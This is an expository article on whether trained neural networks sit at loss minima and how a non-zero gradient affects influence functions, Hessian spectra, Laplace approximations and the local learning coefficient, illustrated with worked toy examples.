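# Measuring Neural Networks Away from a Loss Minimum

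## What an optimum is and how four tools rely on it

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. After training, researchers often want to know things they cannot learn from the loss value alone, such as which training examples shaped a prediction, how certain the network should be, or how complex its solution is. Influence functions, Hessian spectra, Laplace approximations and the local learning coefficient all address such questions by examining how the loss varies near the trained weights. The textbook account of each assumes that these weights are at a local minimum, where no small change to them would reduce the loss, but the weights produced by real training runs usually are not.

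### Loss, gradient and curvature

Write L(w) for the average loss of weights w over n training examples. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe training as the search for the w that makes this average smallest, by many repetitions of the step

w ← w − ηg.

Here g is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives of L with respect to the weights, and η is a small positive step size. The loss rises fastest in the direction of g, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce it. With large datasets, each step uses a noisy estimate of g computed from a random batch of examples. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at any step, including the last.

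A stationary point is a setting of the weights where g = 0. To tell what kind of stationary point it is, one needs the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small change δ in the weights,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

The middle term is the slope and the last is the curvature. An eigenvector of H is a direction along which the curvature acts independently of all other directions. A step of length t along it adds ½ht² to the loss, in addition to the slope's contribution, where h is the eigenvalue. *Diffusion Curvature for Estimating Local Curvature in High Dimensional Data* (2022) gives the usual classification of stationary points: a minimum if all eigenvalues are positive, a maximum if all are negative, and a saddle if the signs are mixed, meaning the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Zero eigenvalues can make this test inconclusive, since w⁴ and −w⁴ both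 have a second derivative of zero at the origin but only w⁴ has a minimum there.

When H is invertible, the quadratic approximation has its own stationary point, displaced from the checkpoint by −H⁻¹g. This displacement is called the Newton shift, and it is zero exactly when the gradient is zero.

Several of the tools need the inverse of H, which does not exist if any eigenvalue is zero and can give unreliable results if some are negative. Practitioners therefore often replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, the part of the Hessian that remains if the network is treated as linear in its weights. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, note that G has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the network's outputs, which holds for squared error and cross-entropy. Damping adds a positive constant ρ to the diagonal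 of the matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by ρ, so G + ρI always has an inverse. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats using G with damping as standard practice.

The training loss is the average loss over the examples in the dataset, whereas the population loss is the expected loss on the distribution the data came from. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out that the training loss is a random quantity, because a different sample would have given a different function. The two losses generally have different minima. Take a "network" with a single weight w that predicts a number x, with loss ½(w − x)². Suppose the ten training numbers average 5 and the population averages 4.6. The training loss is lowest at w = 5, where the population loss still has a gradient of 0.4.

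### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the weights, or a prediction, would change if one training example counted for more or less. Retraining without the example would answer the question directly, but doing so for every example is far too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from robust statistics to modern machine learning, using it among other things to find mislabelled data. If ℓ(z, w) is the loss on example z, the influence of z on the weights is

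−H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w*),

where w* minimises the training loss. Removing z from a dataset of n examples amounts to changing its weight in the average by −1/n, so the predicted change in the weights is H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w*)/n. For the effect on something measurable, such as the loss on a test example, one multiplies by the gradient of that quantity.

The estimate can be close to the true change, as the one-weight example shows. Suppose one of the ten training numbers is 14. At w = 5 its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and H = 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the weight by −9/10 = −0.9. The other nine numbers average 4, so the true change is −1.

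The derivation takes few steps. Let w_ε be the weights that minimise L(w) + εℓ(z, w), the training loss with a little extra weight on z. At this new minimum the gradient of the new objective is zero. Expanding that condition around the old weights w*, with Δ = w_ε − w*, and keeping only the leading terms gives

0 ≈ g + ε∇ℓ(z, w*) + HΔ,

and therefore Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w*). At this point Koh and Liang use the fact that w* minimises the training loss. It makes g zero, the first term disappears, and what is left is proportional to ε. Without the substitution, the Newton shift stays in the answer whichever example one asks about.

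The argument requires more than a zero gradient. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex training loss, which makes H invertible and the minimum unique. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adds that one must be able to compute this minimum, and says the formula's meaning "is not obvious away from an optimum". *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the original expression is undefined when the Hessian is singular or indefinite, which is why current implementations use G + ρI. This replacement guarantees an inverse but does not affect the gradient, which the derivation has already dropped.

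### Hessian spectra

The spectrum of the Hessian is the set of its eigenvalues, one for every weight, usually drawn as a density. Researchers use it to describe the basin around the minimum a network has reached. At a minimum, a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by ½ht², so large eigenvalues correspond to steep walls and eigenvalues near zero to a flat floor. Researchers are interested in the basin's shape largely because of an old heuristic that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Comparing minima requires a single number, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) considers two common choices, the spectral norm (the largest eigenvalue in absolute value) and the trace (the sum of all eigenvalues). *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found that at the bottom of the loss landscape most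 eigenvalues are near zero and a few are much larger.

The Hessian exists wherever the loss has second derivatives, and its eigenvalues describe the curvature there whether or not the point is a minimum. The assumption of a minimum matters when interpreting the eigenvalues. "The loss rises by ½ht²" is correct only if the slope term gᵀδ is zero, and "basin" is the right word only if the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* accordingly limits its curvature-based definition of flatness to critical (stationary) points. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) measures flatness once training has converged, and cautions that networks may converge to stationary points that are not true minima. In the 2017 study of over-parametrised networks, some eigenvalues remained negative long after the loss had stopped falling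 meaningfully, so the paper calls the notion of a basin potentially misleading.

Whether a model is at a minimum also depends on which loss is used. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight language model with 120 billion parameters and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. It computed the loss on short sequences from WikiText-2, a public collection of text, because the details of the model's training data are unknown. The paper interprets the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised this text. That may be right, but the eigenvalues don't show whether the model is at a minimum of the loss OpenAI trained it on, which is a different function of the weights.

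### The Laplace approximation

Bayesian statistics replaces a single best setting of the weights with a probability distribution over all settings, the posterior, which is proportional to the likelihood of the data times a prior. For a neural network nobody can compute it exactly. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian in its place, centred at the posterior's highest point, or mode, with a covariance taken from the curvature there. Let E(w) be minus the logarithm of likelihood times prior. With a Gaussian prior of variance s², and a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, E(w) equals n times the training loss plus ‖w‖²/(2s²), up to a constant. The second term is the familiar weight decay, so minimising a regularised training loss and finding the mode are the same task. Around the mode w_MAP,

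E(w) ≈ E(w_MAP) + ½(w − w_MAP)ᵀA(w − w_MAP),  A = nH + I/s²,

and taking the exponential of −E gives a Gaussian with mean w_MAP and covariance A⁻¹. Directions in which the loss hardly curves receive a wide spread, and averaging predictions over the spread gives error bars.

The area under the same Gaussian yields an estimate of the model evidence, the probability of the data after averaging over the weights:

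evidence ≈ exp(−E(w_MAP)) · (2π)^(d/2) · (det A)^(−1/2),

with d the number of weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe how practitioners use it to choose settings such as the strength of weight decay without setting validation data aside.

The expansion of E has no linear term. Daxberger and colleagues mention that it vanishes at the mode, and *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that this is because the gradient of the regularised loss is zero there. Arbel and colleagues add a second condition, that the matrix A must have only positive eigenvalues, so the point has to be a maximum of the posterior and hence a minimum of E. At a saddle, the supposed Gaussian would grow without limit in some directions. Most deep-learning versions avoid this failure by using the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of H. The resulting covariance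 is valid at any weights, but the choice of matrix does not affect whether the Gaussian is centred in the right place.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models in which many different weights give the same function. It measures complexity by counting good weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum w* of the population loss and a ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. They then take the volume V(ε) of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case

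V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

(In general, a power of log ε multiplies the right-hand side.) A low λ means that plenty of good weights remain as the tolerance shrinks. When we halve an already small tolerance, we need λ more bits to specify the weights.

If a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the points with a loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the low-loss region has a width proportional to ε^(1/4) in each direction and an area proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 divides the first area by 100 but the second by only 10. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) list both values in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* and stress that λ does not measure curvature. For example, 100w₁² + 100w₂² is much steeper than w₁² + w₂² but also has λ = 1. Any minimum that is quadratic in all d directions has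 λ = d/2. The quartic function has a Hessian of zero at the origin, so its Hessian spectrum there is the same as a constant function's.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead use a result of Watanabe's about the free energy, the negative logarithm of the total posterior weight of a neighbourhood. Around a local minimum of the population loss it grows with the number of examples as nL(w*) + λ log n, where L is the training loss. Rearranging, and replacing the free energy with an average that a sampler can reach, they obtain the estimator

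λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

The expectation runs over weights drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The effective inverse temperature nβ sets how heavily the loss counts in the sampling, and theory recommends β = 1/log n. The localisation strength γ pulls the samples back towards w*. To draw them, the method uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

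w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

with the gradient taken on a small batch. The estimate is thus the average rise in loss when noise jostles the weights, in units fixed by nβ. With the pull switched off, the two toy functions come out right: the average rise is 1/(nβ) for the quadratic and 1/(2nβ) for the quartic, and multiplying by nβ gives 1 and 1/2.

This construction depends on w* being a local minimum in three ways. The definition of V(ε) needs a ball containing no point with lower loss than w*, the free-energy formula holds around a local minimum of the population loss, and subtracting L(w*) assumes that it is the lowest loss, from which every increase is measured. A zero gradient at w* is not enough, since saddle points also have zero gradient.

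### Which loss has to be at its minimum

The four tools do not all ask for the same optimum.

| Tool | Loss that w* must minimise | Where the assumption enters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Training loss | g is set to zero after the expansion |
| Hessian spectrum | The loss whose Hessian one computes, usually the training loss | Reading eigenvalues as the shape of a basin |
| Laplace approximation | Regularised training loss | The linear term of the expansion drops out |
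| Local learning coefficient | Population loss | Definition of V(ε), free-energy formula, L(w*) as the floor |

In the one-weight example, these are three different points. The training loss has its minimum at 5 and the population loss at 4.6. Adding a weight-decay penalty of ⅛w² to the average loss moves the regularised minimum to 4, where the plain training loss has a gradient of −1. No single value of w satisfies every row of the table, however long one trains. Some of these gaps are easy to remove in theory. Koh and Liang include any regulariser in the loss, so an influence function and a Laplace approximation then require the same point. The gap between training and population loss is harder to remove because the population loss is never fully available. Lau and colleagues instead run their estimator at a minimum of the training loss, and acknowledge that this uses the same data twice.

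One can still evaluate the formulas away from an optimum, since gradients and Hessians exist at almost any weights and a sampler can start anywhere. Daxberger and colleagues recommend the Laplace approximation as something one can add to a downloaded network. Hoogland and colleagues compute LLC estimates at checkpoints throughout training, though they acknowledge that these checkpoints are typically not local minima of the population loss. In both cases the software returns a number and gives no warning, which leaves open what the number measures if the checkpoint was never at an optimum.

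## Do trained networks sit at optima?

Large trained networks usually do not sit at optima. The most direct test is whether the gradient shrinks to zero when computed over a large part of the training data, rather than over the small batch used in a training step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, ran this test on ResNet-101, an image classifier, using the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They followed the standard recipe, which starts with a step size of 0.1 and divides it by ten every 30 epochs (passes through the data). Within each 30-epoch period the training loss levelled off, but the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) did not fall and stayed roughly between 0.2 and 0.6.

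Sampling noise inflates the estimated gradient norm, so the norm might only look large. Zhang and colleagues checked this by enlarging the sample. Their estimate fell from 2.68 on the smallest sample to 0.70 on about 160,000 images, but the last few enlargements hardly changed it (0.72, 0.71, 0.70). Longer training did not lower the norm either. A 300-epoch run with a constant step size of 0.01 made no clear progress after about epoch 50. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on Wikipedia text, behaved the same way. But on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset that the network can fit almost perfectly, the gradient norm did go to zero. This is expected, because with bounded weights a cross-entropy loss near zero forces the gradient to be near zero too.

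A checkpoint can miss an optimum for four reasons. Training may have stopped early, gradient noise may keep the weights moving, the step size may be too large for them to settle, or the loss may have no finite minimum. More training helps if it stopped early, and a smaller step size helps, at least in principle, with noise and with steps that are too large. If the loss has no finite minimum, only changing the loss helps.

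### Training stopped early

Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, remark that training to convergence "is almost never done". Practitioners often stop when a validation score stops improving, regardless of the training loss.

Language model training, by contrast, stops when the model has gone through the planned amount of data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of one such run, in which a model with 1.61 billion weights was trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). The run took 80,957 steps and covered 0.89 epochs, so the model never saw a document twice. Its loss on a fixed held-out set fell at every milestone, from 2.59 after 350 billion tokens to 2.58 at the end. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a power law to this curve and could not identify any level at which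 it would flatten. By their fit, doubling the data would lower the loss by about another 3.4%.

### Noise keeps the weights moving

A single weight is enough to show how a loss can level off while the gradient persists. Take the loss ½hw², whose gradient is hw, and suppose that each training step sees this gradient plus random noise of variance σ². A step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ². The variance v of the weight therefore settles where

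v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ², which gives v = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

With h = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the weight fluctuates around the minimum at a typical distance of 0.23, and the gradient at that distance is also 0.23 in magnitude. The average loss, ½hv, no longer changes.

Zhang and colleagues describe this state as an invariant measure, a term from dynamical systems for a probability distribution that another update leaves unchanged. If the weights follow such a distribution, each step moves them but leaves the expected loss the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay, the expected change in loss per step, averaged over the first n steps, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof does not assume a smooth loss, but it restricts where training starts. It does not establish whether the average loss approaches a limit, and it concerns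 the average over a run rather than the final checkpoint.

In the one-weight example, cutting the step size η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the typical gradient from 0.23 to 0.07. On ImageNet, the smaller step size gave a larger gradient norm. The norm stayed around 0.4 to 0.5 with a constant step size of 0.1 and was roughly 0.6 to 1.2 with 0.01. A heuristic formula from Zhang and colleagues suggests why. In a steady state, the decrease in loss from following the gradient must equal the increase from overshooting, so the squared gradient norm is proportional to the product of the step size, the curvature along the step, and the mean squared length of the batch gradients. The one-weight example holds curvature and noise fixed, but in the real network both rose enough to outweigh the reduction in step size.

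Lowering the step size does lower the loss, however, and language-model training relies on this. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule the step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then drops. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) recalls the typical loss curve, a slow improvement during the constant phase and a sharp fall during the drop. A popular explanation compares the loss to a river valley, with steep walls on either side of a gently sloping floor. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) writes it with two weights as

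ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

Noise makes x bounce between the valley walls while y drifts slowly down the river. A smaller step size reduces the bouncing, which explains the sudden fall in loss, but it also slows the drift. In this picture, the weights are close to the valley floor by the end of a decay phase, but the floor still slopes along the river, so a decayed checkpoint would be nearly optimal only in the steep directions.

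Training runs differ in how far they lower the step size. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) describes decay to 10% of the peak as common practice, but finds that linear decay to zero gives better models when the amount of data suits the compute budget. OPEN-1B ended at 10%. Checkpoints from the middle of a run are likely to be farther from a minimum, since many were saved while the step size was still high. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) notes that warmup-stable-decay schedules decay before producing an intermediate checkpoint, whereas cosine schedules do not.

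### The step size is too large to settle

Weights can keep moving even without noise. With σ = 0, each step in the one-weight example multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If the curvature h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step moves w to the other side of the minimum and further away from it. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) extend this result to general smooth losses in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot converge to a stationary point where even one Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, except from a set of starting points with zero volume.

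On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. Neural networks often keep improving anyway, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to losses that grow more slowly than a quadratic away from the minimum. Their example is the loss 20w₁² + w₂², whose largest curvature is 40. A step size of 2/39 is just too large, and gradient descent diverges. Applying tanh to this loss flattens it far from the minimum but leaves the minimum and its curvature unchanged. With the same step size, the weights then stay in a bounded region that each update maps into itself. They also trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 2/30. A network without activation functions diverged, whereas networks with tanh or ReLU activations reduced their loss, with many ups and downs.

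Ahn and colleagues also measured how much each step reduced the loss. For very small steps the loss should fall by η‖g‖², so the change in loss divided by η‖g‖² should be close to −1. This ratio was close to −1 in their stable runs but hovered around 0 in the unstable ones, because consecutive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions as the weights jumped back and forth across the valley. They were trying to explain the edge of stability, a regime that other researchers had already observed and named, in which the largest eigenvalue hovers near 2/η.

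The theorem applies only if the minima within reach are too sharp. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) notes that nobody knows whether the theorem's assumptions hold in practice, and proves them for linear networks, which have no activation functions. Its smallest example has the loss ½(1 − xy)². The minima lie on the curve xy = 1, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is x² + y², which is at least 2. With a learning rate of η = 0.4, gradient descent can settle at minima where x² + y² is at most 5. Once η exceeds 1, no minimum is flat enough, and almost every run fails to converge.

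Decaying the step size η raises the threshold 2/η, so a sharp minimum can become reachable late in training. Ahn and colleagues studied constant step sizes with plain or stochastic gradient descent, and they leave open how the account carries over to Adam, the type of optimiser most language models use. Noise and overshooting both produce a level loss with a gradient that stays away from zero, so the ImageNet measurements do not show how much each contributes to the remaining gradient.

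### No finite minimum exists

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. Multiplying the weights v just before such a layer by a positive number k then has no effect on the network's output. Let u be the remaining weights, and let κ be the strength of weight decay, so that the regularised loss is

L(u, kv) + (κ/2)(‖u‖² + k²‖v‖²).

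The first term does not depend on k, and the second gets smaller whenever k does. Any setting with v ≠ 0 can therefore be improved by shrinking v slightly, and the loss has no minimum. (At v = 0 the normalisation would divide by zero.)

Antorán and colleagues give this proof, and Ahn and colleagues use a similar argument to rule out stationary points of any kind. Since the data term does not change along v, its gradient has no component in that direction and cannot cancel the gradient from weight decay. The gradient of the regularised loss therefore has length at least κ‖v‖, however well the network has trained. Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the divisor, which lets stationary points exist in principle. According to Ahn and colleagues, these occur only where the signal entering the layer is about as small as ε, and their sharpness is of order 1/ε, which is far too great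 for gradient descent to settle there.

Dropping weight decay removes this problem but can create another, because the loss may keep falling as the weights grow. Suppose a classifier gets every training example right, and multiply its last layer by a factor c. For a two-class example whose correct answer leads by a margin of 1 at c = 1, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−c)). It falls from 0.31 at c = 1 to 0.000045 at c = 10, and keeps falling as c grows without reaching zero. Weight decay on the last layer would give the loss a minimum at a finite c, provided that no normalisation follows that layer, even though the same penalty removes the minimum for other weights.

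Regression losses can lack a nearby minimum as well. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes channels along which the loss decreases extremely slowly while the output weights of two neurons diverge to plus and minus infinity and their input weights become equal. SGD and Adam entered these channels with high probability in a range of regression problems. The end of such a run looks like a flat minimum with finite weights unless it is inspected carefully.

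### Gradient norms in language-model pretraining

Developers usually log gradient norms from single batches during pretraining, so noise inflates them. For OPEN-1B, the median norm after warmup was 0.128, and 95% of steps had a norm below 0.226. Its main batches held 4.7 million tokens, so its gradients were less noisy than in most runs. Because the data never repeated, each batch gradient estimated the slope of the population loss at the current weights, rather than the slope of a fixed training loss that the run could have driven to zero.

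In some runs the norm rises towards the end. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens and saw its gradient norm more than double. Runs of 10 billion tokens were too short to show the effect. The explanation again involves normalised weights. For plain SGD with weight decay, one step changes their squared length to

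(1 − ηκ)²‖v‖² + η²‖ĝ‖²,

where ĝ is the batch gradient for v. There is no cross term, because ĝ is at right angles to v. The length stops changing when weight decay shrinks the weights as fast as the gradient steps lengthen them, which for small ηκ happens at

‖ĝ‖ / ‖v‖ = √(2κ/η).

This ratio rises as the step size η decays. Reducing η to a tenth of its peak raises the target ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, although near the end of training the weights change too slowly for the actual ratio to keep up. Defazio tested the explanation by reducing weight decay in proportion to the step size, which keeps the target ratio constant. This largely removed the rise and lowered the loss. The success of this correction is better evidence for the explanation than the derivation is, because the derivation is exact only for weights that feed straight into a normalisation layer, which is not quite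 how transformers work.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that gradient norms depend on training settings. Warmup-stable-decay schedules ended with lower gradient norms than the other schedules it compared, and a weight decay of 0.5 made the norms rise sharply late in training. Two language models with the same final gradient norm may therefore be at very different distances from a stationary point, and a model's gradient norm can rise without the model moving away from one.

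### Training on to the nearest optimum

For small networks, one can try to use algorithms designed to find stationary points to continue training until the gradient vanishes, and then measure there. Most of these algorithms are variants of Newton's method, which repeatedly applies the Newton shift −H⁻¹g. Practical versions also check that each step reduces the gradient's norm.

Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) show in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* how these searches get stuck. The kernel of the Hessian H is the set of directions that H maps to zero. Along these directions, the gradient g does not change to first order. At what they call a gradient-flat point, g lies in the kernel, so Hg = 0. If g is not zero, the loss near that point is approximately linear along g, and the local curvature does not indicate how far the slope continues.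 Newton's method needs a step p with Hp = −g, and no such step exists. Minimising the squared gradient norm also fails, because the gradient of ½‖g‖² is Hg, which is zero.

Their two-variable example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

Its only stationary point is the minimum at (−3, 0). At (√2, 0) the second derivative in x is zero but the slope is 3.3, and moving slightly along x in either direction makes the slope steeper. Searches that start nearby often end there.

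Frye and colleagues then ran a Newton-type search 100 times on a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, using 10,000 handwritten digits shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 iterations, 14% of the runs had a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰ and had probably found stationary points. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the remaining 58% reached neither. In 99 of the 100 runs, the search passed through a point where at least half of the gradient lay in the kernel. Even the 14% that probably found stationary points did not find good minima, because their endpoints had the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero, and the Hessian there still had some negative eigenvalues. These networks are tiny, but Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be more common in larger ones, whose Hessians have larger kernels.

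The search works better when it starts with ordinary descent and aims for low loss. *MLPGradientFlow* (Brea, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023) describes software for this purpose and tests it on small networks for which a perfect fit exists. Many runs reached a loss of around 10⁻³², the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Almost 20% had still not fully converged after 10,000 steps of an accurate solver followed by up to 300,000 Newton steps. The software can add a penalty on very large weights to ensure that a finite stationary point exists, but this changes the loss. Brea and colleagues recommend the software for networks with at most a few thousand weights, because computing and inverting the Hessian becomes impractical for larger ones. For OPEN-1B, the full Hessian would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

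Methods that never store the Hessian avoid this obstacle but still need many passes over the data. Training OPEN-1B for 0.89 epochs took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, so a full pass takes about a month. Training for 300 epochs, which failed to bring down the gradient on ImageNet, would take about 25 years on the same GPUs. It would also produce a different model from the one under study, because the model would have seen each document hundreds of times.

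### Why a small gradient norm is not enough

A small gradient norm at a checkpoint does not prove that a minimum is close, because the norm depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a network's normalised weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the training-loss gradient with respect to those weights by ten.

The distance to a stationary point also depends on curvature. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the size of the Newton shift is |slope/h|, so a slope of 0.001 puts the stationary point of the quadratic approximation 0.001 away if h = 1, and 1,000 away if h = 10⁻⁶. Cross-entropy on separable data is an extreme case. In the example above, the slope with respect to c falls from 0.27 at c = 1 to 0.000045 at c = 10, but the curvature falls by nearly the same factor, so the Newton shift only goes from 1.37 to 1.00. However large c becomes, the quadratic approximation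 places the minimum about one unit further on, even though the loss has no minimum.

A strict cutoff on the gradient norm doesn't solve the problem either. One of the searches by Frye and colleagues stopped with a squared gradient norm of 2 × 10⁻⁵, lower than any they saw during ordinary training of the same network, yet almost all of the remaining gradient lay in the kernel of the Hessian. Brea and colleagues found points with tiny gradients and a smallest Hessian eigenvalue near zero that were probably still on their way to a lower minimum. Judging how far a checkpoint is from an optimum requires comparing the gradient with the curvature in each direction, and that comparison is least reliable where the curvature is close to zero.

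## What a non-zero gradient does to a local measurement

Keeping the gradient in the second-order expansion of the loss gives two numbers: how far the checkpoint is from the stationary point that the formulas assume, and how much loss separates the two. Completing the square in that expansion gives

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½(δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g).

Only the last term depends on δ, and it vanishes at the Newton shift, δ = −H⁻¹g. If every eigenvalue of H is positive, this point is the minimum of the approximation, and its loss is ½gᵀH⁻¹g lower than the checkpoint's. Along an eigenvector with slope g and curvature h, the drop is g²/(2h).

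Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, do the same algebra for a Laplace approximation, where the shift is the error in the Gaussian's centre and the loss drop is a missing term in the log evidence. (They print the corrected centre as w + H⁻¹g, but their own completed square gives w − H⁻¹g.)

### A two-weight example

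Take the loss L = 2w₁² + 0.05w₂², which has its minimum at the origin and the Hessian H = diag(4, 0.1) everywhere. Suppose training stops at (0.1, 1).

| | Steep direction (w₁) | Flat direction (w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 4 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Newton shift | −0.1 | −1 |
| Excess loss | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The total excess loss, ½gᵀH⁻¹g, is 0.07. The flat direction contributes 6% of the squared gradient norm, but 71% of the excess loss and 99% of the squared distance to the minimum.

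Ordinary training makes this imbalance worse. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 moves the weights to (0, 0.975). The gradient norm falls from 0.41 to 0.10, while the distance to the minimum falls only from 1.005 to 0.975. Reducing that distance to a tenth of its value takes about 90 more steps.

The Newton shift also determines how large a step must be before the curvature term exceeds the slope term. A step t along an eigenvector changes the loss by gt + ½ht², and the slope term is larger when |t| is less than 2|g/h|, which is twice the Newton shift. In the flat direction, the slope term is larger for steps shorter than 2. Moving w₂ by 0.1 towards the minimum lowers the loss by 0.0095, whereas the curvature term alone would raise it by 0.0005.

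### Where the shift becomes unreliable

These numbers are exact because the example is quadratic. In a real network, the expansion holds only near the checkpoint, and the Newton shift can extend far outside that region. The same problem appears in the two-variable function that Frye and colleagues used to illustrate gradient-flat points. Its minimum is at x = −3, and its curvature in x passes through zero at √2, about 1.414. The Newton shift is −68 at x = 1.42 and +28 at x = 1.40, although the minimum is about 4.4 away in both cases.

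The inverse does not exist at exactly √2, so a common substitute is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. It gives a shift of zero, as it would at a stationary point, although this point is gradient-flat and not stationary.

Negative eigenvalues cause a different failure. The quadratic has a maximum along their directions, so the Newton shift leads uphill and the "loss drop" is negative. Immer and colleagues note that full Newton steps typically diverge, though linear least squares is an exception. A large computed shift is therefore good evidence that the network is not at a minimum, but it doesn't reliably show where the minimum is.

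### Curvature depends on coordinates

A non-zero gradient also makes the Hessian depend on how we parameterize the weights, so the same model with the same loss can have zero, positive or negative curvature. For example, the loss L = w has a second derivative of 0 at w = 1. If we write w = u², the loss becomes u², and its second derivative is 2 at u = 1, which is the same model. If we instead write w = √u, the loss becomes √u, and its second derivative at u = 1 is −¼.

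*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* derives the general rule. If P is the matrix of first derivatives of the old weights w with respect to the new ones u, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

H_u = PᵀHP + Σₖ gₖ∇²wₖ,

where ∇²wₖ contains the second derivatives of the k-th old weight with respect to the new ones. The second term is the gradient multiplied by the bending of the coordinates. At a stationary point it disappears, and what remains can change the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are positive, negative or zero. Away from a stationary point, even the signs are open to change. In the two-weight example, w₂ = √u turns the flat part of the loss into 0.05u, which has no curvature at all.

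Such changes of variables are common. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) lists weight normalisation, which stores a weight vector as a length and a direction, and the practice of storing a variance as its logarithm. In the paper's test on one trained network, rewriting the network with weight normalisation left the fit to the data unchanged but lowered the Laplace estimate of the log evidence from −212.7 to −227.1, partly because the new form has more weights.

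*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses "reparametrisation" in a second sense, to mean different weights that give the same function in one fixed coordinate system. Its example is the network w₁·ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Dividing w₁ by a positive number α and multiplying w₂ by α leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the Hessian, even at a minimum. A Laplace approximation therefore depends on which of the equivalent settings the optimiser reached. The paper's formula for the change in the Hessian has no gradient term, so for a general nonlinear transformation it holds only at a stationary point.

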